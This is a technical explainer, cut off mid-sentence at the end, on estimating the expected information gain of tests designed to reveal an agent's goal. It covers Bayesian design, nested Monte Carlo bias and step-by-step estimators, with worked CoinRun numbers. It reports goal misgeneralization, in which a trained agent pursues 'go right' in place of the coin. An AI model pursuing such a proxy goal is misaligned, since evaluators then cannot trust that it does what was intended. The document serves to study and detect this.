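# Estimating the expected information gain of tests of an agent's goal from a limited number of rollouts

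## Goals, tests, rollouts and expected information gain

The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the amount by which its result can be expected to reduce the experimenter's uncertainty about an unknown quantity. Experimenters can use it to compare experiments before running any of them. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it as a criterion in 1956. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) surveys research on such criteria, which has applications ranging from clinical trials to sensor placement.

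The unknown quantity can be an agent's goal. The behaviour seen so far often fits several goals equally well, so to find out which one the agent has, an evaluator must find a situation in which those goals would lead to different behaviour. If the agent acts partly at random, a single observation will rarely be enough to identify the goal. The evaluator then has to work out, usually by simulation, how much she can expect to learn from each situation.

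### The coin and the right-hand wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated this result in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

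An observer could not have predicted this from the training levels, because an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to go right behave identically when the coin is at the right. Moving the coin separates them imperfectly, since an agent heading right sometimes runs into the coin by accident and an agent seeking the coin may die on the way. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%, a gap that may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Seeing an agent get the coin once is therefore weak evidence about its goal.

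### Terms

A *goal hypothesis* is a possible account of what the agent is trying to achieve, such as "collect the coin" or "go right". The evaluator lists the hypotheses and gives each hypothesis g a *prior* probability, p(g), so that the probabilities sum to one. A *test*, which statisticians call a design, is an environment, a starting state or a prompt in which she will observe the agent.

To predict an agent's behaviour from a goal hypothesis, the evaluator must also assume a *policy* for that hypothesis, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), which infers an expert's reward function from demonstrations, uses a Boltzmann-rational policy. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes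 that action and acts optimally from then on. The agent acts at random when β = 0 and approaches optimal behaviour as β grows. Langosco and colleagues mention another option, which is to train a fresh agent on each candidate reward and collect its behaviour, but they add that the exact probabilities of that behaviour are then intractable to compute.

A *rollout* is one simulated run of a policy in a test, which produces a sequence of states and actions. The *outcome*, y, is what the evaluator records of the rollout, either the whole sequence or a category such as "went to the coin". Recording only a category can lose information and never adds any, but it leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate.

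Once the real agent has taken test t and produced outcome y, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*:

p(g | y, t) = p(g) · p(y | g, t) / p(y | t)

The denominator is the *marginal probability* of the outcome, its probability averaged over all the goal hypotheses by their current weights:

p(y | t) = Σ_g p(g) · p(y | g, t)

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next test.

This approach assumes that the policies resemble what the real agent would do if it had the goal in question, and that the true goal is on the list. Huan and colleagues note the corresponding requirement for scientific models, that the one which generates the data be among those under consideration. The true goal is easily left off the list. Langosco and colleagues point out that their agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and an evaluator who had listed only "coin" and "right" would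 have kept dividing all her probability between those two, whatever she saw. They also concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. An EIG is therefore the information we would expect a test to yield if the list, the prior and the policies were correct.

### Two forms of the same quantity

Entropy measures the evaluator's uncertainty. For a list of goals it is H(g) = −Σ_g p(g) log p(g), which is zero when one goal has all the probability and reaches log K when K goals are equally likely. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

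The EIG of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(t) = H(g) − Σ_y p(y | t) · H(g | y, t)

where H(g | y, t) is the entropy of the posterior that follows outcome y. An equivalent form starts from the rollouts:

EIG(t) = Σ_g p(g) Σ_y p(y | g, t) · log( p(y | g, t) / p(y | t) )

Suppose a goal g is drawn from the prior and an outcome y is then drawn from that goal's policy in test t. Over many such draws, the average of −log p(g) is the prior entropy, and the average of −log p(g | y, t) is the expected posterior entropy. Their difference, the expected information gain, is the average of log( p(g | y, t) / p(g) ), which by Bayes' rule equals the average of log( p(y | g, t) / p(y | t) ).

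The log-ratio form suits simulation. The evaluator draws a goal, runs its policy, and calculates how much more probable the outcome was under that goal than on average across goals. That average, the marginal probability, is harder to calculate because it involves every goal. If she has to estimate it by further sampling, the result is a nested Monte Carlo estimate.

Huan and colleagues recount a justification for using a logarithm in the EIG that José Bernardo gave in 1979. Suppose the evaluator must report a probability for each goal and receives a payment that depends only on the probability she gave to the true one. Honest reporting is her best strategy only if the payment is logarithmic. The EIG is then the increase in her expected payment from seeing the outcome before she reports.

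The EIG is never negative, but a single outcome can leave the evaluator less certain than before. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that the agent wants to go right, with an entropy of 0.500 nats, and that a coin-seeker would reach the moved coin with probability 0.8 and a right-seeker with probability 0.3. If the agent takes the coin, the posterior probability of "go right" drops to 60% and the entropy rises to 0.673 nats. Averaged over both outcomes, the entropy still falls by 0.084 nats.

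### How far the outcome distributions differ

When the goals come from a list, the log-ratio form has a familiar reading. For any one goal, the inner sum over outcomes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that goal's outcome distribution and the mixture of all of them, a measure of how badly the mixture would serve as a description of that goal's behaviour. The EIG averages these divergences by the prior. Statisticians know that average as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here with the prior probabilities as weights. It can also be written as a difference of entropies, those of the mixture and of its parts:

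EIG(t) = H(y | t) − Σ_g p(g) · H(y | g, t)

A test therefore has zero expected information gain exactly when every goal with a positive prior leads to the same distribution of outcomes. The original training levels are such a test, or very nearly, for an evaluator who is unsure whether the agent's goal is "coin" or "right".

The EIG also cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, because the posterior entropy over listed goals cannot fall below zero. It reaches that limit only when each possible outcome leaves a single possible goal. Langosco and colleagues came close to such a test when they tried to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall", two goals that lead to the same place in ordinary levels. They gave the level an end wall that the agent could pass through, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued to the right. If a wall-seeker would always have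 stopped and a right-seeker would always have gone through, the test's EIG was the full ln 2 = 0.693 nats for an evaluator with equal priors on the two goals.

A series of tests also cannot be expected to yield more information in total than the entropy the evaluator started with. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use this limit to bound the expected number of demonstrations. They prove that, until their learner is reliable, some available demonstration has at least a certain minimum EIG, and they divide the starting entropy by that minimum to get the bound.

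The EIG also cannot exceed the entropy of the outcome. Ten equally likely goals have an entropy of ln 10 = 2.303 nats, or 3.32 bits, and a test with two possible outcomes has an EIG of at most one bit. Even if such tests were ideal, the evaluator would need at least four to be sure of identifying the goal.

### The coin example worked through

Suppose two goal hypotheses have equal priors, and the coin has been moved for the test. For illustration, let the coin-seeking policy go to the coin with probability 0.8 and the right-seeking policy with probability 0.3. The evaluator records only whether the agent went to the coin.

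The marginal probabilities come first:

p(coin) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

p(no coin) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45

Next, for each goal and outcome, she divides the outcome's probability under the goal by its marginal probability, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by the probability under the goal.

| Goal | Outcome | Probability under goal | Ratio to marginal | Log ratio (nats) | Product |
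|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | coin | 0.8 | 1.4545 | 0.3747 | 0.2998 |
| Coin | no coin | 0.2 | 0.4444 | −0.8109 | −0.1622 |
| Right | coin | 0.3 | 0.5455 | −0.6061 | −0.1818 |
| Right | no coin | 0.7 | 1.5556 | 0.4418 | 0.3093 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 0.1376 for the coin-seeking policy and 0.1274 for the right-seeking one. These are the two divergences from the mixture. Weighted by the priors, they give

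EIG = 0.5 × 0.1376 + 0.5 × 0.1274 = 0.1325 nats

which is 0.1325 / 0.6931 = 0.191 bits.

We can check this result with the entropy form. The prior entropy is ln 2 = 0.6931 nats. If the agent goes to the coin, the posterior probability that it wants the coin is 0.4 / 0.55 = 0.727, and the entropy is 0.5860 nats. If it does not, that probability is 0.1 / 0.45 = 0.222, and the entropy is 0.5297 nats. The expected posterior entropy is 0.55 × 0.5860 + 0.45 × 0.5297 = 0.5606 nats, so the expected information gain is 0.6931 − 0.5606 = 0.1325 nats.

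So one run of this test provides about a fifth of the information the evaluator needs, even though "80% against 30%" sounds quite decisive. The figure is also sensitive to the assumed policies. If the right-seeking policy hit the coin 55.5% of the time, as the baseline agent in *CoinRun* did, and the coin-seeking policy still hit it 80% of the time, the EIG would drop to 0.035 nats.

### Information is not unpredictability

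The difference-of-entropies form shows that the entropy of a test's outcome is the EIG plus the average entropy that would remain if the evaluator already knew the goal. Choosing the test whose outcome is hardest to predict therefore maximizes the EIG when that remaining entropy is the same for every test. Huan and colleagues note that this is true of some models, such as when an instrument adds noise of a fixed distribution to each reading. It need not hold for agents, since a policy can be nearly deterministic in one situation and close to random in another.

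Four imaginary levels, again with equal priors, make the difference plain.

| Level | P(coin), coin-seeking | P(coin), right-seeking | Outcome entropy (nats) | EIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin moved, sometimes on the way right | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6881 | 0.1325 |
| Coin moved, never on the way right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6730 | 0.4228 |
| Coin at the end, hazard kills half of all agents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6931 | 0 |

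An evaluator who ranked these levels by entropy would put the deadly level first, although she could learn nothing about the goal from it. She would also rank the ordinary moved coin above a placement with three times its expected information gain.

Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld in which this mistake makes the learner's method fail. It has 36 squares, some of them mud, water or lava with unknown penalties, and the learner chooses the square from which an expert will start its next demonstration. One corner is a "jail" that the expert can enter but never leave. All five actions there have the same effect, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them uniformly, whatever the penalties elsewhere. Each step in jail therefore has an action entropy of ln 5 = 1.609 nats but gives no information about the rewards. Kweon, Hwang and Park had proposed in 2023 to choose starting points by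 the sum of predicted action entropies along the demonstration. In jail that sum grows with every step, reaching about 24 nats at the 15-step cap that Bajgar's group had to impose.

A learner that follows the entropy score asks for a demonstration from jail, learns nothing, and so asks for jail again. In Bajgar and colleagues' 16 random instances of the jail gridworld, the entropy score always selected the jail square, while their two EIG-based scores led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations every time. The jail is a contrived counterexample. In random gridworlds without a jail, the entropy score did better than random choice at first, but later stalled on squares where several actions were about equally good.

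### What the score costs

To avoid the entropy trap, the evaluator needs the outcome probabilities under each goal for every test she is considering. These were given in the coin example, but in practice she has to obtain a policy for each goal and run it in each test. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 GPU hours for each agent they trained, so training policies for ten goal hypotheses would take about 300 GPU hours. She would need to do this only once if the same policies can be used in all the tests.

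Fifty rollouts for one goal in one test is a modest number. If the true probability of going to the coin is 0.8, the observed frequency still has a standard error of about 0.057. With 10 goals, 200 candidate tests and 50 rollouts for each pair, the evaluator needs 10 × 200 × 50 = 100,000 rollouts before testing the real agent.

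## When the calculation is nested and when it is not

If the evaluator can compute both probabilities in the ratio exactly, she can estimate the expected information gain with a simple average of log ratios over simulated rollouts. If she has to estimate either probability by sampling, the calculation is nested, because the average then contains the logarithm of another average.

### What the evaluator can compute

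The calculation is simplest when the goals are on a list and their policies supply action probabilities. The evaluator draws a goal, runs its policy, and computes the probability of the resulting rollout under every policy on the list. Summing these probabilities, weighted by the prior, gives the rollout's exact marginal probability. Averaging over rollouts then gives an unbiased estimate of the expected information gain, and its only error is noise from the limited number of rollouts. Scoring the 100,000 rollouts of the earlier example under all 10 policies requires a million probability calculations but no further simulation.

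If the goals form a large or continuous space, she cannot add up over all of them. The unknown penalties in Bajgar's gridworld, for instance, can take any value between −100 and 0. She can still draw goals from the prior and estimate the marginal from the draws. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, write the resulting estimate as

EIG(t) ≈ (1/N) Σ_n [ log p(y_n | g_n, t) − log( (1/M) Σ_m p(y_n | g_nm, t) ) ]

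Here g_n is the goal that produced outcome y_n, and g_n1 to g_nM are M fresh draws from the prior. The inner average is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the function is concave, so subtracting it makes the estimated EIG too high on average. Rainforth and colleagues point out that if the outer calculation were linear in the inner average, one inner draw per rollout would be enough, and the two averages would merge into one. Because of the logarithm, M has to grow with N, or the estimate will converge to a wrong value however many rollouts she runs.

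Each new goal also needs its own policy, which may take a lot of computation to find. In their first paper on the subject, Bajgar and colleagues therefore draw one set of reward functions and use it twice. Each reward function generates some rollouts, and the marginal probability of a rollout is its average probability over the whole set.

Sometimes the evaluator can only sample outcomes. A commercial language model may return text without probabilities, and a human demonstrator doesn't provide them either. The same problem can arise when she knows a policy's action probabilities but records only a category of outcome, such as "went to the coin". The policy gives the probability of each path, but the probability of the category is the sum over every path that ends at the coin. In a small gridworld, she can compute this sum exactly by tracking the probability of being on each square, one step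 at a time. In a game like CoinRun, she would have to estimate it by counting how often the agent reaches the coin, and frequencies from a limited number of rollouts introduce their own bias.

The last difficulty arises when an agent's actions depend on steps that the evaluator does not record. For example, a language model may write out some reasoning before it acts. She can read off the probability of the action given that reasoning, but the probability of the action given the goal is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. Both probabilities in the log ratio are then averages. Statisticians call unrecorded quantities like this reasoning nuisance parameters, and *Laplace-Based Strategies for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Nuisance Uncertainty* (Bartuska, Espath and Tempone, 2023) gives the corresponding estimate, which has two inner loops. The same problem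 arises if she obtains the policy for a goal by training neural networks, because each network supplies action probabilities but a different random seed would have produced a different network.

The calculation need not be nested if the tester will be able to read the real agent's reasoning during the test. She can treat the reasoning as part of the outcome, and the probability of the whole text is then the product of the token probabilities that the model supplies. If she will see only the action, this method overestimates the expected information gain because it counts information she won't receive.

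### Few possible outcomes

Nesting is avoidable when a test has only a few possible outcomes and the evaluator can compute their probabilities for any goal she draws. Rainforth and colleagues sum over the outcomes instead of simulating them. For outcomes y_1 to y_C and goals g_1 to g_N drawn from the prior, their estimate is

EIG(t) ≈ (1/N) Σ_n Σ_c p(y_c | g_n, t) · log p(y_c | g_n, t) − Σ_c p̂(y_c) · log p̂(y_c)

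where p̂(y_c) = (1/N) Σ_n p(y_c | g_n, t)

This is the difference-of-entropies form of the EIG with the prior replaced by a sample from it. The estimator still takes the logarithm of an average, but it uses the same average for every goal in the sample, so the average becomes more accurate as N grows and needs no separate inner sample. The evaluator computes the outcome probabilities for N goals, compared with about N times M evaluations in the nested version.

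The advantage of the reformulated estimate grows with the number of evaluations. Its mean squared error falls in inverse proportion to that number, while the nested estimate's error falls at best in inverse proportion to the number's two-thirds power. Ten times as many evaluations therefore shrink the first error by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 4.6 at best. If the possible goals come from a finite list, the evaluator can replace the 1/N weights with the prior probabilities. This makes the formula exact, and it is how the 0.1325 nats for the moved coin was calculated.

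Rainforth and colleagues tested both estimates on a model from psychology. The experimenter asks a participant questions of the form "Would you prefer £A now, or £B in D days?" and wants to learn two things about her: how steeply she discounts delayed money, k, and how erratically she answers, α. The model puts the probability that she chooses to wait at

0.01 + 0.98 · Φ( (B / (1 + e^k · D) − A) / α )

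where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is what the delayed sum is worth to her today, and the two constants allow for an occasional careless answer. They fixed the delayed offer at £100 in 50 days and varied only A. The average value of k in their prior is −4.5, at which the delayed £100 is worth about £64 now.

At A = £70 they compared both estimates with a reference value from 10 billion samples, and the errors fell at the rates the theory predicts. Then they used 10,000 samples per question with each method to estimate the EIG for every whole-pound value of A from 1 to 100, and repeated this ten times. The ten curves from the nested estimate were far more scattered than those from the reformulated one. The best question is at the peak of the curve, and scatter makes the peak hard to locate.

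### Questions for a language model

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same estimate to a case where nobody can list all the hypotheses. In the game of 20 Questions, one language model questions another to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. The possible targets correspond to goals, and the questions to tests. The questioning model proposes a varied batch of hypotheses, and the method discards those that contradict earlier answers and gives the rest equal weight. The model also proposes candidate questions. For each question and hypothesis, the method reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model's output probabilities, without sampling any answers. It then uses the formula to calculate each question's EIG from these probabilities, and asks the question with the highest EIG.

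Choudhury and colleagues restrict the questions to multiple choice so that they can sum over a short list of answers, which free text would not provide. Entropy becomes much harder to estimate as outcomes grow more complex, and they also warn that the entropy of a language model's predictions over long texts is usually not a sensible measure of uncertainty.

Several earlier methods assumed that the hypothesis determines the answer. The EIG then reduces to the entropy of the answer, which brings back the entropy trap. Choudhury and colleagues give the example "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" A questioner who knows who the person is would find this almost as hard to answer as one who doesn't. They ran six language models on three sets of 100 targets each, and the full EIG led to more correct guesses than answer entropy in all 18 combinations of model and set, by 13 percentage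 points on average. Leaving out the entropy within each hypothesis saves no computation, because that entropy is calculated from the same probabilities as the entropy of the answer.

For a consistent probability model, the EIG is the same whether we measure the drop in uncertainty about the hypothesis or about the answer. A language model is not consistent in this way, because the combined probabilities depend on whether it generates the hypothesis or the answer first. When Choudhury and colleagues measured uncertainty over hypotheses instead of answers, the success rate fell in every combination, by 28.5 points on average. An evaluator who uses a language model to simulate agents with different goals would probably do better to ask it how an agent with a given goal would act than what goal a given action suggests.

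The quality of the draws also mattered, because a good estimate of the EIG cannot make up for hypotheses that already conflict with the evidence. With GPT-4o-mini on animals, the success rate was 88% for the full method and 18% when the questioner used the model's own unfiltered beliefs.

### The probability of a whole rollout

A rollout of 50 steps with five actions at each has far too many possible outcomes to sum over, but its probability has a convenient structure. Number the steps from 1 to L, and write π_g for the policy assumed for goal g. Leaving the test out of the notation, the probability of a rollout τ is

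p(τ | g) = p(s_1) · Π_i π_g(a_i | s_i) · p(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i)

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the last is the environment's response to each action. Neither depends on the goal. They therefore appear as the same common factor in p(τ | g) and in the marginal, and they cancel in the ratio, as Bajgar and colleagues note:

log( p(τ | g) / p(τ) ) = log Π_i π_g(a_i | s_i) − log Σ_g′ p(g′) · Π_i π_g′(a_i | s_i)

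The evaluator thus needs to be able to run the environment, but she does not need to know its transition probabilities as long as she records the agent's actions. If she records only the agent's positions, and two different actions can lead to the same square, the transition probabilities no longer factor out.

The marginal probability of a rollout in the last term is the average, over goals, of the product of the action probabilities along the whole rollout under each goal. An easy mistake is to average the policies into one blended policy first and then multiply its action probabilities along the rollout, which gives a product of averages instead of an average of products.

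If two goals are equally likely and their deterministic policies choose different actions at each of 10 steps, any rollout has probability 1 under one goal and 0 under the other. Its marginal probability is therefore 1/2, and the EIG is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The blended policy instead gives each action a probability of 1/2 and the rollout a probability of 1/1024. This makes the EIG 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 nats, ten times the evaluator's initial uncertainty. She has in effect counted the same information at every step, although the first action was enough to identify the goal.

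The mistake is harder to spot when the policies are less extreme. Suppose an agent passes two forks, and at each the coin-seeking policy turns towards the coin with probability 0.8 and the right-seeking policy with probability 0.3. The marginal probability of two turns towards the coin is (0.64 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.365, but the blended policy gives 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The true EIG of the two forks is 0.233 nats, and the wrong order gives 0.265, which looks plausible. The error can raise the score but never lower it, because on average no other distribution predicts the rollouts as well as their true marginal does.

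### One step at a time

The blended policy becomes correct if the evaluator updates its weights as the rollout proceeds. Let h_i be the history up to the i-th action, and w_i(g) the posterior probability of goal g given that history. The probability that the next action will be a is then

m_i(a) = Σ_g w_i(g) · π_g(a | s_i)

The product m_1(a_1) m_2(a_2) ... over the whole rollout is exactly the average of products above, because each factor is the marginal probability of the actions up to that step divided by the marginal probability of the actions up to the previous step. In the example with 10 deterministic steps, the first factor is 1/2. The weights are then 1 and 0, so all the later factors are 1.

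The log ratio of the whole rollout is therefore a sum of log ratios for the single steps:

log( p(τ | g) / p(τ) ) = Σ_i log( π_g(a_i | s_i) / m_i(a_i) )

Now hold the history fixed and average the i-th term over what is still open at that point: the goal, with weights w_i(g), and the action, which follows that goal's policy. The result is the EIG of a single action, with the current posterior in place of the prior:

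I_i = H(m_i) − Σ_g w_i(g) · H(π_g(· | s_i))

Averaging over histories gives the chain rule for information:

EIG = E[ I_1 + I_2 + … + I_L ]

The environment's responses add no terms, because they do not depend on the goal.

If the goals are on a list, the evaluator can compute every I_i exactly from the action probabilities. She simulates a rollout, adds up the I_i of the states it visits, and averages these sums over rollouts. The estimate still depends on which histories she samples, but the I_i at each step doesn't depend on the action drawn there. This is an example of Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random value with its exact conditional average.

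For the two forks, I_1 is 0.1325 nats. I_2 is 0.1081 after a turn towards the coin and 0.0909 after a turn away from it. A rollout's sum is therefore 0.241 or 0.223, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The plain log ratio ranges from −1.89 to 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.553. The true value is 0.233. With 100 rollouts, the standard error would be 0.055 for the average of the plain log ratios and 0.0009 for the average of the step-by-step sums.

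Forks of this sort make the method look better than it usually is, since the agent faces the same choice whatever it did before. In most environments an early action changes which states come later, and the method doesn't remove the noise this causes. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the benefit for long texts. The EIG contains the same kind of divergence, between a goal's distribution and the mixture. They compared a GPT-2 model trained to write film reviews with a copy fine-tuned to write positive ones, using 512 prompts and 4,000 continuations of each prompt. With one continuation per prompt, computing the divergence exactly at each token reduced the estimate's standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, around a mean of 6.76. Doubling the number of samples would have reduced it by about as much. The extra work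 is small, because a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens anyway.

The step-by-step sum can also never be negative, unlike a plain average of log ratios. The evaluator carries a set of weights forward, so she does not have to multiply hundreds of small probabilities, whose product can be too small for a computer to represent. Bartuska and colleagues describe this underflow as a frequent problem with nested estimates.

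Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that the step-by-step estimate never has a higher variance than the plain one, but this is not true in general. Suppose there are three equally likely goals with deterministic policies. The first action separates goal 1 from the other two, and the second separates goal 2 from goal 3. Every rollout identifies its goal, so the plain log ratio is always ln 3 = 1.099 nats, with zero variance. The step-by-step sum is 0.637 for a rollout from goal 1, where the second action gives no further information, and 1.330 for the others. Its average is also 1.099, but its standard deviation is 0.327. In the plain log ratio, a more surprising first action is offset by a less informative second one, and averaging each step separately removes this offset. The same can happen with two language models, so the theorem would need a further condition. The step-by-step version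 will usually be better when policies are noisy, but the evaluator can easily compute both from the same rollouts and compare their spread.

### Groups of goals and the PAC-EIG score

Often the evaluator only needs to know what kind of goal an agent has, not exactly which one. Bajgar and colleagues face a similar question in their PAC ("probably approximately correct") paper, where the aim is an apprentice policy that is very likely to be close to optimal. The learner doesn't need precise rewards for this, only whether the apprentice's choice is correct, approximately correct or not correct for each state and each alternative action. A full set of these verdicts is called a configuration, and the PAC-EIG score of a starting state is the expected information that a demonstration from that state gives about the configuration.

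To estimate the expected information gain about the configuration, Bajgar and colleagues sample possible value functions from the current posterior. For each one, they work out its configuration and simulate an expert's demonstration τ. They then average log p(τ | configuration) − log p(τ) over the sample. Several value functions can share a configuration, so p(τ | configuration) is itself an average over policies. To compute it, they average the action probabilities at each state across all the sampled value functions with that configuration, then multiply these averages along the demonstration.

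This is a product of averages. It ignores what the earlier actions in a demonstration reveal about which value function the expert is using, so it treats the expert as if it might switch value functions at every step. This mistake inflates the score when it is made in the marginal but lowers it when made in the conditional term, because there it makes the demonstration look less probable under its own configuration than it is.

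In an extreme case, averaging policies step by step can give an impossible EIG estimate. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's goal belongs to group A, which contains two equally likely goals, or is the single goal B, and that A and B have equal priors. All three policies are deterministic and choose different actions at each of 10 steps. One rollout settles the question, so the EIG is 0.69 nats. A rollout from group A has probability 1/2 given the group, but step-by-step averaging makes it 1/1024. With the correct marginal of 1/4, the log ratio for that rollout is −5.55 instead of 0.69, and the estimated EIG is −2.43 nats, which is impossible because EIG cannot be negative. If she also computed the marginal by averaging all three policies at each step, weighted by their priors, the estimate would be 6.93 nats.

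The two orders agree for a demonstration that consists of a single action, so the many experiments in the PAC paper that ask for one action at a time are unaffected. They also agree when no two sampled value functions share a configuration, which may well be common in a gridworld of 64 squares, where there are far more possible configurations than samples. But in that case the conditional term is the probability of the demonstration under one value function, and the estimate is the same as the one for information about the reward itself. Bajgar and colleagues found that their reward-based and regret-based scores performed about equally well in the 64-square gridworld, and suggest that learning about the reward there goes along with learning about the regret. The scores could also have performed alike because too few value functions were sampled to tell them apart.

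An evaluator who groups goals can avoid the problem by keeping the goals separate until the end. For each goal, she multiplies the action probabilities along the rollout. She then averages these products within each group, using the prior weights inside that group, before taking the logarithm. If a group is too large to list, she also has to estimate that average from a sample, and the calculation again needs two inner loops.

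## Bias and variance of nested Monte Carlo

More rollouts make a nested Monte Carlo (NMC) estimate vary less from run to run, but they do not remove its upward bias. The moved coin is a convenient example for measuring both errors because, with only two goals on the list, its EIG can be computed exactly without NMC. The exact value is 0.1325 nats.

### The procedure

The evaluator chooses a number of outer samples, N, and a number of inner samples, M. For each outer sample she takes the following steps:

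1. Draw a goal g_n from the prior, run its policy in the test, and record the outcome y_n.
2. Compute the probability of y_n under the policy for g_n.
3. Draw M fresh goals from the prior and compute the probability of the same outcome y_n under each of their policies.
4. Average those M probabilities. The result, p̂_M(y_n), is an estimate of the marginal probability of y_n.
5. Record the logarithm of the probability from step 2 divided by the average from step 4.

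The estimate is the mean of the N recorded values. It requires N rollouts, about T = N × M inner probability calculations and, if the space of goals is continuous, about T policies. Reusing the N outer goals as the inner sample, as Bajgar and colleagues do, would reduce the number of policies to N. However, Beck, Dia and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fast Bayesian experimental design* that reuse generally introduces a further bias.

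### Why the estimate is too high

Suppose a coin-seeking agent has taken the moved coin, which it does with probability 0.8, and the evaluator draws four inner goals. If she draws two coin-seekers and two right-seekers, the inner average is 0.55, which is the true marginal probability, and the log ratio is 0.375 nats. If she draws three coin-seekers and one right-seeker, the average is 0.675 and the log ratio is 0.170 nats. If she draws one coin-seeker and three right-seekers, the average is 0.425 and the log ratio is 0.633 nats.

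These last two draws are equally likely, and their averages differ from the true marginal by 0.125 in opposite directions. But the mean of their log ratios is 0.401, above the correct 0.375. The logarithm is steeper at small values, so an inner average that is too low raises the log ratio more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it.

Jensen's inequality is the general form of this argument. For a concave function such as the logarithm, the average of the function is at most the function of the average, so

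E[ log p̂_M(y) ] ≤ log E[ p̂_M(y) ] = log p(y | t)

NMC subtracts the left-hand side of the inequality when it should subtract the right-hand side. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the inequality is strict whenever the inner average is random, so the bias is positive for every finite M.

### How large the bias is

Write the inner average as p(y | t) · (1 + ε), where ε is its relative error. This error is zero on average, and its variance is 1/M times the variance of the ratio p(y | g, t) / p(y | t) over goals drawn from the prior. For small errors, log(1 + ε) is approximately ε − ε²/2. The first term averages to zero and the second to minus half the variance. Averaging over outcomes gives

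bias ≈ C / (2M), with C = Σ_y p(y | t) Σ_g p(g) · ( p(y | g, t) / p(y | t) − 1 )²

Beck and colleagues prove this result and show that the remaining terms are of order 1/M². The constant C is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution of goal and outcome and the product of their marginal distributions. It is zero when the outcome is independent of the goal. The EIG is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the same two distributions, so both C and the EIG measure the dependence between goal and outcome.

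For the moved coin, the ratios are 1.4545 and 0.5455 if the agent takes the coin, and 0.4444 and 1.5556 if it does not. Their variances are 0.2066 and 0.3086, and so

C = 0.55 × 0.2066 + 0.45 × 0.3086 = 0.2525

With M = 10, the predicted bias is 0.2525 / 20 = 0.0126 nats, about a tenth of the true EIG. The example is small enough to compute the exact bias by summing over the possible numbers of coin-seekers among the inner draws, which gives 0.0131 nats. With M = 1, the predicted bias is 0.126 nats and the exact bias is 0.147, which makes the average estimate 0.279 nats, more than twice the true EIG.

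The doubling is expected, because C is about twice the EIG whenever all the ratios are close to 1. NMC therefore multiplies the EIG of a weakly informative test by roughly 1 + 1/M. For more informative tests, C can be much larger. The EIG is the average logarithm of the ratio over pairs of a goal and an outcome it produced, and the average of the ratio itself over these pairs is 1 + C. By Jensen's inequality again, C is at least e^EIG − 1, so the number of inner draws needed for a given bias grows at least exponentially with the information that the test provides. C has no upper limit when the space of goals is continuous, but with K goals on a list it cannot exceed K − 1, which it reaches when every outcome identifies the goal.

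### Splitting the budget between outer and inner samples

The variance of the estimate is close to V/N, where V is the variance of the exact log ratio. For the moved coin, V is 0.228. Beck and colleagues also give a smaller term of order 1/(NM) for the randomness of the inner draws. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, or approximately

MSE ≈ V/N + C² / (4M²)

For a fixed total T = NM, the mean squared error is smallest when M = (C²T / 2V)^(1/3). The best M therefore grows as T^(1/3) and the best N as T^(2/3), so N is proportional to M². With these choices, the squared bias is half the variance, and the mean squared error falls as T^(−2/3).

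If the evaluator can compute at most 10,000 inner probabilities for the moved coin, the best M is about 11. The errors of some splits, in nats, are as follows.

| Outer samples N | Inner samples M | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.147 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.151 | 0.151 |

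The first row is the most misleading in practice. Repeated runs would agree to within about 0.01 nats, and the evaluator could not tell from them that every estimate was off by more than the EIG itself.

Rainforth and colleagues tested these rates on a model with a known answer. Like the second term of the NMC estimate, the quantity they estimated is the average logarithm of a marginal density, and the estimator has to approximate that density from inner draws. Across 1,000 independent runs, the mean squared error fell as T^(−2/3) when N was proportional to M², and only as T^(−1/2) when N was proportional to M. With M fixed, the variance shrank at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate of 1/T, but the estimates converged to a wrong value.

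They also looked for the best split at each budget, writing N as T^α. In the limit the best α is 2/3. At T = 1,000 it was around 0.5, which means about 32 samples in each loop, and at T = 10 million it had risen only to around 0.6. The approximation above accounts for both figures. It implies

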